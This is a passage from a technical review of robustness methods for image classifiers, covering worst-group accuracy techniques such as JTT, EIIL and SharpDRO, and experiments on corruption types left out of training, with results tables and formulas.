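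On Waterbirds, JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% with ordinary training to 86.7%, closing 75% of the gap to group DRO's 91.4%. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy from 47.2% to 81.1%, closing 81% of the gap to group DRO's 88.9%. Across these and two text datasets, it closed an average of 75% of the gap.

### Environment Inference for Invariant Learning

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, also start from a flawed network, but they use it to construct groups. Their method, EIIL, has three steps:

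1. Train a reference network in the ordinary way and then keep it fixed.
2. Divide the training examples into two environments between which the relation of the reference network's outputs to the correct labels differs as much as possible.
3. Train a new network with a method that requires group labels, using the two environments as groups.

For the second step, every example $i$ gets a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment $e$. If $f$ is the reference network and its outputs are all multiplied by a number $w$, the loss in environment $e$ is

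$$R^e(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i(e)\,\ell\big(w f(x_i), y_i\big).$$

The program sets the probabilities to make the slope of $R^e$ at $w = 1$ as steep as possible. If a reference network uses only the background, its answers are right on pictures where background and bird match, so larger outputs would lower the loss there. Larger outputs would raise the loss on pictures where the two conflict, because the network gets those wrong. Separating the matching pictures from the conflicting ones therefore gives steep slopes in both environments. On the real Waterbirds data, most of the conflicting pictures ended up in the same environment.

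Creager and colleagues then trained with group DRO on these environments and reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.7%, compared with 60.3% for ordinary training and 84.6% for group DRO with the true groups. EIIL closed 76% of the gap, about the same share as JTT, although its accuracy was eight points lower. The two papers used different baselines. Liu and colleagues report 72.6% for ordinary training and 91.4% for group DRO with the true groups, and EIIL's 78.7% would close only 32% of that gap.

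EIIL depends on the reference network learning the misleading feature. Creager and colleagues tested this with coloured digits, where colour usually indicated the label in training but contradicted it in testing. They varied how reliable shape was by changing how many training labels were wrong. When colour was the better guide in training, the reference network learned colour and EIIL worked well. When fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, the reference network learned shape, and ordinary training did well while EIIL failed.

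### Group labels in the validation set

JTT and EIIL train the network without group labels, but someone has to choose the number of epochs, the weight $\lambda$ and other settings. Liu and colleagues chose the settings with the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which required group labels for that set. They then chose again using average accuracy, which requires no group labels. The table gives the worst-group accuracy on the test pictures. Learning from Failure, an earlier method, trains a deliberately biased network alongside the final one and gives more weight to examples that are hard for the biased network.

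| Method | Waterbirds, settings chosen with group labels | Waterbirds, without | CelebA, with group labels | CelebA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |

JTT loses nearly all its advantage without group labels in validation. Its scores of 62.5% and 40.6% are close to the 60.0% and 41.1% that Sagawa and colleagues measured for ordinary training with standard settings. The JTT paper's higher baselines for ordinary training, 72.6% and 47.2%, also used settings chosen with group labels.

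JTT needs few labels. It still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with a validation set of 119 pictures, though halving that set lowered the result to 76.0%. On CelebA, 993 pictures were enough for 82.2%. But somebody must already know which groups to label, which is a harder requirement. For corruptions, a developer can only build a validation set with labelled snow if they expect snow and have pictures of it.

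EIIL has the same weakness. Creager and colleagues tuned it on worst-group validation accuracy for recognising toxic comments. For other tasks, they reused where possible settings that had worked in earlier studies, and they acknowledge that their results are therefore optimistic.

Later papers often state this dependence more openly. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) classes JTT and EIIL as supervised by validation groups, separately from methods that use no group labels. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses worst-group accuracy to select the final version of every network, including those trained with methods designed to work without group labels. This treats the methods equally, but the scores don't measure how well any of them would work for a developer without group labels.

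A method that uses group labels only from the validation set can nearly match group DRO in worst-group accuracy. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports that MAPLE, one such method, reaches 91.7% on Waterbirds and 88.0% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO.

Some methods use the validation labels for more than choosing settings. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) saves several versions of a network during training, refits the last layer of each on validation pictures balanced across groups, and keeps the version with the best worst-group accuracy. Its average over four datasets is 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to group labels. The validation pictures and their group labels are in effect training data, since they help fit the final classifier.

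Worst-group accuracy is lower without any group labels, but it has improved. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) compares methods that have no group labels in training or validation, and most did much worse than they do with labels. Across several datasets, ordinary training averaged 57.7% worst-group accuracy, and the paper's own method, which combines several classifiers, averaged 73.9%. On CelebA the paper's method reached 84.6%, compared with 88.9% for group DRO in the JTT paper, although the experimental setups differ. *SAGE* (2026) adds generated images to the training data. Its worst-group accuracy is higher than that of the best earlier method without group labels in training or validation, by 0.8 points on Waterbirds and 7.7 points on CelebA, and it has no such labels either.

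Another option is to infer group labels for the validation set, but errors in those labels can make validation scores useless for choosing a network. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), the network with the best validation score on the Follicles dataset also scored best on the test data when the true group labels were used. With inferred labels, choosing by validation score was little better than picking a network at random, possibly because the labelling method had found a different spurious correlation.

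Even correct group labels don't guarantee robustness if a group's contents change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the smallest Waterbirds group between training and testing, and the worst-group accuracy of most existing methods fell notably. A label such as "snow" has the same limitation, because it covers both light flurries and blizzards.

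### SharpDRO

Corruptions, unlike the Waterbirds backgrounds, give the network no misleading clue about the label. Snow, for example, falls on all kinds of signs. Heavy snow is still hard to handle because it hides details and is rare in the training data. Huang and colleagues designed SharpDRO for this case and built versions of it with and without group labels.

They assume that damage to a picture comes from random events, such as faults in transmission, and that the number of events determines its severity. They therefore draw the severity $s$ of each picture from a Poisson distribution with mean 1:

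$$P(s) = \frac{e^{-1}}{s!}.$$

About 36.7% of the pictures are clean, 36.7% have severity 1, 18.4% have severity 2, 6.1% have severity 3, 1.5% have severity 4 and 0.3% have severity 5. At most about 150 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, or 15 per class, have severity 5.

A large network can fit these few pictures exactly and still fail on new ones like them. Huang and colleagues argue that its loss on such pictures is sharp, meaning that it rises steeply when the network's parameters change slightly. They measure sharpness by the largest increase that a small change $\epsilon$ can cause:

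$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \max_{\|\epsilon\|_2 \le \rho}\big[\,\mathcal{L}(\theta+\epsilon) - \mathcal{L}(\theta)\,\big].$$

The training objective adds this penalty to the loss, and it computes both on a distribution that gives more weight to the worst examples. Since $\mathcal{R}$ subtracts the current loss, the sum is the loss after the most harmful small change to the parameters. Adversarial training similarly uses the loss after the most harmful small change to the pixels.

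To find that change, the paper approximates the increase in loss by $\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)\cdot\epsilon$. The constraint in the formula limits the ordinary length of $\epsilon$, its $L_2$ norm. Under that limit the best choice follows the gradient:

$$\epsilon^* = \rho\,\frac{\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)}{\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)\|_2}.$$

But the paper gives the solution as $\rho\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta))$, which changes every parameter by $\rho$. This solves a different problem, in which $\rho$ limits the change to each parameter separately (the $L_\infty$ norm). With a gradient of $(3,4)$ and $\rho = 0.05$, the $L_2$ step is $(0.03, 0.04)$ and the sign step is $(0.05, 0.05)$. The two steps are similar with two parameters, but in a network with a million parameters the sign step is 1,000 times longer than the stated limit. The paper's convergence proof analyses a third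 version, which adds $\rho$ times the gradient without normalising it.

When the training data include severity labels, SharpDRO treats each severity as a group and updates the group weights much as group DRO does. Without the labels, it scores each picture by how much confidence the network loses when its parameters change:

$$\omega_i = \max_k f_k(\theta; x_i) - \max_k f_k(\theta+\epsilon^*; x_i),$$

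where $f_k$ is the probability that the network gives to class $k$. Dividing each score by the average score gives the picture's weight. If confidence falls from 95% to 93% on a clean picture and from 80% to 50% on a noisy one, the scores are 0.02 and 0.30, and the noisy picture counts 15 times as much. In an experiment with Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, scores tended to rise with severity, but the ranges for different severities overlapped.

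The sharpness penalty and the emphasis on difficult pictures worked well only together. In the same experiment, with severity labels, SharpDRO had 84.7% accuracy at severity 5, compared with 78.8% for ordinary training. Accuracy was 78.2% without the sharpness penalty, which leaves plain group DRO, and 75.4% when sharpness was penalised equally on all the pictures. SharpDRO takes about twice as long to train as an ordinary network because it computes two gradients per step.

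### The value of severity labels

Huang and colleagues tested SharpDRO with and without severity labels on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet30, which have 10, 100 and 30 classes. At severity 5, the version with labels was more accurate on CIFAR-10, with 84.7% compared with 84.3% under Gaussian noise and 84.5% compared with 82.3% under JPEG compression. The version without labels was slightly more accurate on CIFAR-100 with Gaussian noise (54.1% compared with 53.8%) and on ImageNet30 with JPEG compression (82.5% compared with 82.1%).

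The next table subtracts the accuracy without labels from the accuracy with labels for every severity, in percentage points. Severity 0 means clean pictures.

| Dataset and corruption | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10, JPEG | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10, snow | 1.5 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
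| CIFAR-10, shot noise | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −1.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-100, Gaussian noise | 1.6 | 2.1 | 5.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | −0.3 |
| CIFAR-100, JPEG | 1.1 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-100, snow | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.4 | −1.5 |
| CIFAR-100, shot noise | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 2.4 | −0.7 | −1.1 |
| ImageNet30, Gaussian noise | 1.3 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 1.1 | −1.4 | 0.3 |
| ImageNet30, JPEG | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.7 | −0.4 |
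| ImageNet30, snow | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| ImageNet30, shot noise | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 | −1.0 | −1.4 | −0.1 |
| **Average** | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Severity labels improved accuracy in 57 of the 72 cells, but the average gain was only 0.7 points. The average gain was largest on clean pictures, although one would expect labels to help most on rare, heavily damaged ones. It was smallest at severity 5, where the version without labels did better in five of the 12 cases.

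The choice of training method made more difference. At severity 5, SharpDRO without labels was on average 3.4 points more accurate than ordinary training, while group DRO with labels was only 0.8 points more accurate. Group DRO was more accurate than JTT, which had no labels, in eight of the 12 cases, but JTT sometimes did better. On CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise at severity 5, for example, JTT had 79.8% accuracy and group DRO had 78.2%.

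Individual results in the table deserve little weight. Each is an average of three training runs, and most of the reported standard deviations are between 0.01 and 0.04. If these are percentage points, they are remarkably small for such experiments. If they are fractions, they equal 1 to 4 percentage points, which is more than most of the gaps in the table.

### Results with smaller networks

Holland and Hamada (2024), in *Making Robust Generalizers Less Rigid with Soft Ascent-Descent*, found that SharpDRO's public code differs from the description in its paper. The code uses the normalised gradient instead of its sign, and computes it from the average loss over all the pictures, not the loss at the worst severity. It then combines two updates, one that reduces the average loss and one that reduces the group-weighted loss at the changed parameters. Holland and Hamada could not find code for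 the version without severity labels, or tell how Huang and colleagues had implemented it, so half of the comparison in the table above is hard to reproduce.

Holland and Hamada mainly criticise the choice of network. Huang and colleagues used only a large one, a 28-layer residual network. Holland and Hamada repeated the experiment on noisy pictures with a simple network that had two convolutional layers. SharpDRO's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies at the six severities, was far below that of ordinary training on all three datasets, even though SharpDRO had the severity labels.

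They suggest that a small network has high losses on many pictures of every severity. The severity with the highest loss at a given step may then depend largely on chance, and training may emphasise pictures that are too damaged or unusual for the network to learn anything general from them. Changing how often each severity occurred mattered much less. With the large network, the results were similar whether all severities were equally common or the most severe damage was the most common.

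Holland and Hamada's alternative, COCE, needs no severity labels and half as many gradient computations. In their experiments it works as follows:

1. Find the median loss $m$ and replace each loss $\ell$ by $m + 2\max(0, \ell - m)$. This treats all losses below the median alike and doubles the excess of those above it.
2. Penalise the distance of each adjusted loss from a chosen threshold $\eta$.

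The second step lowers losses above the threshold and raises those below it, which discourages the network from fitting easy pictures ever more closely at the expense of hard ones. For example, if the median loss is 0.4, a picture with a loss of 1.0 gets an adjusted loss of 1.6. With the large network, COCE's balanced accuracy was close to SharpDRO's and better than ordinary training's. With the small network, both methods did worse than ordinary training, but COCE's shortfall was much smaller.

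In all of SharpDRO's experiments, the training and test pictures have the same type of corruption, so the small gap between its versions with and without severity labels does not measure accuracy on a type absent from training. If the training pictures are all clean, there is only one severity, and SharpDRO with labels cannot use its group weights. Holland and Hamada trained on clean pictures and tested on noisy ones, so they had to replace it with a method that penalises sharpness on all pictures equally. COCE was at least as accurate as ordinary training in that test, and on CIFAR-10 it matched the sharpness method.

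## Corruption types missing from the training data: the size of the gap

In the experiments on severity labels, networks were trained and tested on the same type of corruption, and the labels raised accuracy by only 0.7 points on average. Leaving a corruption type out of the training data can lower accuracy on that type by anywhere from almost nothing to more than 50 points.

### A missing noise type

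Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) measured one of the largest gaps in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. They grouped part of ImageNet into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair, so guessing gives an accuracy of 6.25%. They then trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on these categories. The training pictures came in nine versions: colour, greyscale, low contrast, blurred, high-pass filtered (keeping only fine detail), phase noise (shifting the waves that make up a picture), rotated, uniform noise and salt-and-pepper noise. Uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel, and salt-and-pepper noise turns a random share of the pixels black or white.

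Nine networks were each trained for 100 epochs on a single version of the images. Each network beat human observers by a wide margin on the distortion it was trained on, although there were no human results for salt-and-pepper noise. The observers saw each image for only 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limited further visual processing.

On distortions it had not trained on, a specialist was sometimes slightly better than the network trained on ordinary colour pictures, and sometimes worse. Every network that had not trained on a given kind of noise was close to chance on it, including the specialist for the other kind, although the two kinds look much alike to a person.

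Geirhos and colleagues then trained two networks for 200 epochs, each on eight of the nine versions. One was trained without uniform noise and the other without salt-and-pepper noise. Each reached about 11–14% on the missing noise, compared with over 70% for a specialist. The aware-agnostic gap was therefore at least 56 points.

The noisy pictures still contained enough information for people to recognise many of the objects. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, note that people got about 50–60% right at a level of uniform noise where the ordinary networks in the 2018 study did no better than guessing. One of those networks, ResNet-152, answered "bottle" for almost every picture with strong uniform noise.

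Geirhos and colleagues also trained networks on uniform noise together with one other distortion. Accuracy rose on the trained distortions and on a few others. But these networks trained for 200 epochs instead of 100, and the network trained only on uniform noise also improved with longer training, so the second distortion may have contributed little to the gains.

### All-but-one training on CIFAR-10-C

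Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) obtained far better results with a similar design in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. For each corruption type in CIFAR-10-C, they trained networks on the other types and tested them on the missing one. They trained a separate network for each severity and tested it at the same severity. Software problems kept motion blur and snow out of the training data, so there are results for 13 types. These include speckle noise and Gaussian blur, which the benchmark normally reserves for validation, in place of Gaussian noise and frost.

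The table shows accuracy averaged over the five severities. The last column shows how far accuracy with all-but-one training falls below 96.3%, the ordinary network's accuracy on clean pictures.

| Family | Missing type | Ordinary training | All-but-one training | Gain | Shortfall from 96.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Shot | 67.7% | 93.4% | 25.7 | 2.8 |
| Noise | Impulse | 54.3% | 90.2% | 35.9 | 6.1 |
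| Noise | Speckle | 70.4% | 93.5% | 23.1 | 2.7 |
| Blur | Defocus | 84.6% | 95.0% | 10.4 | 1.3 |
| Blur | Gaussian | 72.7% | 94.5% | 21.8 | 1.8 |
| Blur | Glass | 56.8% | 85.0% | 28.3 | 11.2 |
| Blur | Zoom | 80.5% | 94.1% | 13.7 | 2.1 |
| Weather | Fog | 90.0% | 90.6% | 0.6 | 5.7 |
| Weather | Brightness | 94.9% | 94.1% | −0.9 | 2.2 |
| Digital | Contrast | 82.3% | 90.2% | 7.9 | 6.1 |
| Digital | Elastic | 86.0% | 92.2% | 6.2 | 4.1 |
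| Digital | JPEG | 80.1% | 88.1% | 8.0 | 8.2 |
| Digital | Pixelation | 73.2% | 93.7% | 20.5 | 2.6 |
| **Average** | | 76.4% | 91.9% | 15.5 | 4.4 |

The average gain was 28.2 points for noise, 18.5 for blur and 10.7 for digital corruptions. There was no gain on average for fog and brightness, which ordinary training already handled well. Accuracy on clean pictures fell from 96.3% to 95.5%.

The gains compare all-but-one training with ordinary training, so they don't measure the aware-agnostic gap. That would also require a specialist for each corruption. The last column gives a rough upper limit on the gap, since a specialist is unlikely to classify damaged pictures better than the ordinary network classifies clean ones. By this estimate, leaving a type out of training lowered accuracy by at most 4.4 points on average, and the limit exceeds ten points only for glass blur.

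The networks trained at exactly the severity used in the test, so only the corruption type was new. A developer facing an unknown corruption would not have this advantage.

### Why the results differ

Most of the 13 types had a close relative in the training data. For example, the network tested on shot noise had trained on speckle noise, and the one tested on defocus blur had trained on Gaussian blur. A single relative can provide most of the benefit. When Yin and colleagues added only Gaussian noise to the training pictures, accuracy on shot noise was 92.3%, almost as high as with all-but-one training. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* reports a similar pattern in ImageNet-C. From results for thirty networks trained on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it predicts that a network robust to one kind of noise will also be robust to the others.

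Robustness carries over less well to unseen corruption types when training includes only a few. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50 networks on one or several ImageNet-C corruptions. For example, they trained one network on pixelation alone and another on Gaussian noise, contrast, motion blur and JPEG compression. They chose the type and severity at random for each training image. They tested most corruptions both with the JPEG compression of the published files and without it. Most of the networks, with some exceptions, were robust only to the corruptions in their training data.

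The strength of the noise is a more plausible reason for the failures in Geirhos and colleagues' experiment than the lack of a related corruption in training, because each network had trained on the other kind of noise. Salt-and-pepper noise closely resembles the impulse noise in CIFAR-10-C, on which all-but-one training reached 90.2%. But the CIFAR-10-C noise was mild enough for an ordinary network to classify 54.3% of the pictures correctly, while Geirhos and colleagues' ordinary network was close to chance. Their salt-and-pepper noise replaced up to 95% of the pixels, although they used an intermediate level for this comparison. Before adding uniform noise, they also converted the pictures to greyscale and reduced the contrast to 30%.

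Neither group varied only the severity of the noise. The pictures, categories and training distortions also differed, so severity is probably only part of the explanation.

The two groups also chose different reference points. Geirhos and colleagues measured how far a network fell short of a specialist, whereas Yin and colleagues measured how far it rose above ordinary training. The share of the gap that training on other corruptions recovers puts both results on one scale:

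$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{a_{\text{held-out}} - a_{\text{ordinary}}}{a_{\text{specialist}} - a_{\text{ordinary}}},$$

where each $a$ is an accuracy on the missing corruption. If ordinary training is at chance and a specialist gets 70%, Geirhos and colleagues' networks recovered at most about 12%. For Yin and colleagues, clean accuracy can stand in for the specialist. All-but-one training then recovered 90% of the gap for shot noise, 72% for glass blur and 78% on average. These shares would be higher if real specialists fell short of clean accuracy. The disagreement therefore remains after allowing for the different reference points.

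The recovered share can be misleading when there is little accuracy to recover. For fog, the same calculation gives only 10%, yet the network classified 90.6% of foggy pictures correctly.

A weak specialist can also make the gap look smaller than it is. In *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017), Dodge and Karam fine-tuned networks on noise or blur and found that they remained well below human accuracy, even on the distortion they had trained on. The task was to distinguish ten dog breeds, and it was easier for people because they could take their time and look at examples of each breed while they decided. The networks also had only 250 training pictures, whereas Geirhos and colleagues used about a fifth of ImageNet's 1.2 million. A network trained on so little data may fall far short of what is possible, even when the corruption is known.

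### Training with Gaussian noise

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, found that training on Gaussian and speckle noise of a well-chosen strength carried over surprisingly well to unseen corruptions, which disputed the view that such training helps only against noise. With a ResNet-50, it matched the best earlier results on ImageNet-C. Accuracy rose further when they trained the network against the most harmful distribution they could find for noise drawn independently at each pixel.

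Gaussian noise is one of the 15 test corruptions in ImageNet-C, so an average over all 15 includes a type the network has trained on. Speckle noise is one of the four extra types. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an earlier version of Hendrycks and Dietterich's paper, offers these four for training as well as validation.

Yin and colleagues measured where training with Gaussian noise helps on ImageNet. They trained a ResNet-50 with noise of random strength, up to a fixed limit, and tested it on 12 of the ImageNet-C corruptions. The table averages their results by corruption family and lists Gaussian noise separately because it was in the training data.

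| Family | Types tested | Ordinary training | Training with Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in training | Gaussian | 44.9% | 69.6% |
| Other noise | Shot, impulse | 42.5% | 68.0% |
| Blur | Defocus, glass, zoom | 42.9% | 47.2% |
| Weather | Fog, brightness | 63.5% | 57.1% |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic, JPEG, pixelation | 56.4% | 56.9% |

Nearly all of the benefit carried over to the other kinds of noise. On the nine corruption types other than noise, the average gain was only 0.3 points. Accuracy rose from 41.9% to 52.2% on glass blur but fell from 57.2% to 47.4% on fog and from 44.5% to 35.8% on contrast. The losses were larger on CIFAR-10-C, where accuracy on contrast fell from 82.3% to 57.0%.

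These results show that an improvement in the average can hide serious losses on individual corruptions. A developer who trains with Gaussian noise because the future corruption is unknown will do worse than with ordinary training if that corruption turns out to be fog. The results do not refute Rusak and colleagues, who tuned the noise more carefully.

Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2021) found similarly mixed results in *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness*, using MNIST-C, a set of handwritten digits with 15 corruptions. They added Gaussian noise of a single strength to the training images of a small neural network. Average accuracy on the corruptions rose only from 85.5% to 87.8%. Accuracy rose from 33.8% to 95.6% on digits with a stripe across them, but fell from 93.9% to 64.6% on fog and from 98.8% to 75.1% on brightness. They note that Rusak and colleagues' method depends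 on careful calibration.

Rusak and colleagues reached 92.2% on the same benchmark, but with a different network. Comparisons across papers are unreliable here even for ordinary training. Tibo and colleagues got 86.3% with what should have been the same network and training as an earlier paper that reported 91.9%.

### One model for a known list

Developers who know which corruptions may occur can train one network on all of them, but a specialist network trained on only one might do better on that corruption. In Geirhos and colleagues' experiment, both networks trained on eight versions of the pictures had high accuracy on all eight. The experiment does not show exactly how much accuracy these networks lost by training on all eight versions instead of one, because the specialists trained for only half as many epochs.

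Tibo and colleagues made a closer comparison on MNIST-C. They kept a classifier trained on clean digits and placed a second network in front of it to turn corrupted pictures back into clean-looking ones. This transfer model learns as follows:

1. An encoder compresses both clean and corrupted pictures into the same kind of short code.
2. One decoder learns to rebuild the clean pictures from their codes, and another learns to rebuild the corrupted ones.
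3. In use, the encoder compresses a corrupted picture and the decoder for clean pictures rebuilds it. The classifier labels the result.

The corrupted examples need no labels, and the transfer model is trained without their clean originals. Tibo and colleagues trained either 15 transfer models, one for each corruption, or one joint model for all of them, and varied the number of corrupted examples per type. The next table gives the average accuracy over the 15 corruptions, excluding clean digits. The support vector machine is an older kind of classifier.

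| Corrupted examples per type | Neural network, separate models | Neural network, joint model | Support vector machine, separate models | Support vector machine, joint model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 87.8% | 87.8% | 79.9% | 82.1% |
| 1,024 | 90.5% | 91.0% | 85.4% | 84.6% |
| 30,000 | 92.3% | 91.6% | 87.1% | 84.5% |

With 128 examples per type, the joint model was at least as accurate as the separate ones, possibly because it could learn from all 15 types together. With 30,000 examples per type, the separate models were more accurate by 0.7 points for the neural network and 2.5 points for the support vector machine. For the support vector machine, using the joint model lowered accuracy on digits with zigzag lines from 97.2% to 84.2%, but made almost no difference for most kinds of noise and geometric change.

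The separate models also had more information at test time, because Tibo and colleagues always used the one that matched the picture's corruption. In practice, a system would first have to identify the corruption. Dodge and Karam describe a gating network from their earlier work that estimates the type and level of distortion and passes the picture to a suitable specialist. Geirhos and colleagues' two noise specialists were near chance on each other's noise, so a system that confused the two types would make a specialist almost useless. A joint model avoids this risk, and on MNIST-C it performed only slightly worse on average than the separate models.

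### Larger training sets

Later networks were much more robust to the distortions used in 2018. Wichmann and Geirhos describe a 2021 comparison of 52 networks, including CLIP and several recent designs, with people on 17 sets of distorted or otherwise unusual pictures. Architecture and training method had little systematic effect, but networks trained on at least 14 million pictures came close to human robustness, and two exceeded it on average. None came close to people on strongly blurred pictures, and most older designs remained well below human level when trained only on ImageNet.

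The models in these results were not deliberately trained on the test distortions, but a very large training set may contain similar ones by chance. *SwordBench* reports that, at severity 4, Gaussian and shot noise were the only ImageNet-C corruptions that consistently lowered accuracy across the recent image models it compared. Knowing about an unusual corruption can still help a recent network a great deal, as it did for the mosaic images in LAION-C.

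*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares architectures, pretraining and optimisation methods on a broader test, which covers 11 common corruptions and 12 adversarial attacks.

### Transferring robustness from a teacher

In *BIRD* (2025), Pogoncheff and Beyeler study whether a network can become robust without training on corrupted pictures itself. This network, the student, first trains on clean pictures. Fine-tuning also uses only clean pictures, while the student learns to represent them similarly to a teacher, a second network that has trained on corrupted pictures from a simpler dataset.

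For a batch of pictures, let the rows of $U$ and $V$ contain the internal responses of the teacher and the student at chosen layers. The training program minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha)\big(1 - \mathrm{CKA}(U,V)\big), \qquad \mathrm{CKA}(U,V) = \frac{\|V^\top U\|_F^2}{\|U^\top U\|_F\,\|V^\top V\|_F},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary classification loss and $\alpha$ sets the balance. CKA, short for centred kernel alignment, compares which pictures each network treats as similar, after subtracting the average response from each column. It equals 1 for identical representations. (The paper's formula also squares the two norms in the denominator, which would break this property and is probably a misprint.)

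The teachers trained on the 15 standard corruption types. Pogoncheff and Beyeler then tested the students on the four extra types: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. This reverses the benchmark's usual split. The appendix lists brightness twice among the 15 training types and omits elastic distortion, probably by mistake.

The results below are averages over three network designs. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. Overall accuracy covers both clean pictures and pictures with the four held-out corruption types. The last column shows what share of the gap to a corruption-trained student BIRD closed.

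| Teacher and student data | Overall accuracy before | Overall accuracy after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 | 52.6% | 57.1% | 76.1% | 73.8% | 32.6% |
| CIFAR-10 to TinyImageNet | 21.3% | 24.3% | 56.5% | 53.4% | 16.2% |
| CIFAR-100 to TinyImageNet | 21.3% | 25.7% | 56.5% | 53.7% | 23.4% |

BIRD recovered more of the gap in all three cases than the best alternative, which fine-tunes a robust network while limiting changes to its internal features. The alternative recovered 16.2%, 5.8% and 17.8%. BIRD gained 3 to 4.5 points but lost 2 to 3 points on clean images. Based on the recovered shares, the students remained roughly 9 to 16 points below the ceiling.

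Pogoncheff and Beyeler also tested which teachers worked best, using 432 teacher-student pairs and varying the corruptions in the teachers' training data. The best single predictor of students' accuracy on corrupted pictures was how well the teacher's internal features still indicated the correct label for such pictures. It explained more than half of the variation in that accuracy.

The low recovery shares are consistent with the high ones from all-but-one training, because Yin and colleagues' networks trained directly on many corrupted pictures, while BIRD's students had none and depended on what a teacher had learned from a different dataset. All four test types were similar to some of the teacher's corruptions, so a completely new type could be harder.

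Pogoncheff and Beyeler describe the ceiling as the accuracy of a student trained with access to the corruptions, but do not specify whether those included the four test types. If they did, the remaining gap includes the value of knowing the type. If the student trained only on the other 15, the gap measures the value of having corrupted training pictures at all.

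## Why robustness carries over to some corruptions and not others

Training with Gaussian noise made networks better on other kinds of noise but worse on fog. Networks trained on every corruption but one usually did well on the one left out. Researchers have proposed two main explanations. One is based on whether corruptions change fine or coarse detail, and the other on how similarly they affect a trained network's internal features.

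### The frequencies in a picture

The Fourier transform rewrites a picture as a sum of waves, which are striped patterns of light and dark. A low-frequency wave has few stripes across the picture and describes broad areas such as sky or road. A high-frequency wave has many stripes and describes edges and texture. The picture's spectrum gives the strength of each wave. In photographs, the low frequencies are by far the strongest.

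To find which frequencies a corruption $C$ changes, Yin and colleagues computed the spectrum of $C(X) - X$ for many pictures $X$ and averaged the results. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so it has far more high-frequency content than a photograph does. Many blurs remove fine detail, so they mainly change the high frequencies, while fog and reduced contrast mainly change the low ones.

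For contrast, this follows from the definition. Reducing contrast moves every pixel towards the picture's mean $m$, so that $C(X) = m + k(X - m)$ for some $k$ between 0 and 1. The difference is

$$C(X) - X = -(1-k)(X - m),$$

a faint negative copy of the picture. Apart from the average brightness, its spectrum has the same shape as the picture's own, and photographs are mostly low-frequency.

To place every corruption on one scale, Yin and colleagues measured its share of high-frequency energy,

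$$\frac{\|H(C(X)-X)\|^2}{\|C(X)-X\|^2},$$

where $H$ is a filter that removes the low frequencies. For the 32-by-32-pixel pictures of CIFAR-10, the filter keeps a block of 27 by 27 frequencies out of 32 by 32. Noise that is equally strong everywhere therefore scores about 729/1,024, or 71%. "High" and "low" are relative terms here, and a corruption with a lower score than noise can still be high-frequency compared with a photograph.

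### How noise training changes a network

A Fourier heat map shows which frequencies a network is sensitive to. Yin and colleagues made one as follows:

1. Choose one frequency and add a wave of that frequency, at a fixed strength, to each test picture.
2. Record the network's error rate on these pictures.
3. Repeat for every frequency and plot the error rates on a grid, with the lowest frequencies in the centre.

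On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network made many errors when images were perturbed at any frequency except the lowest ones. Networks trained with Gaussian noise or adversarial examples were much more robust at high frequencies but somewhat less robust at the very lowest. When the researchers added only the lowest-frequency part of random noise, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the other two.

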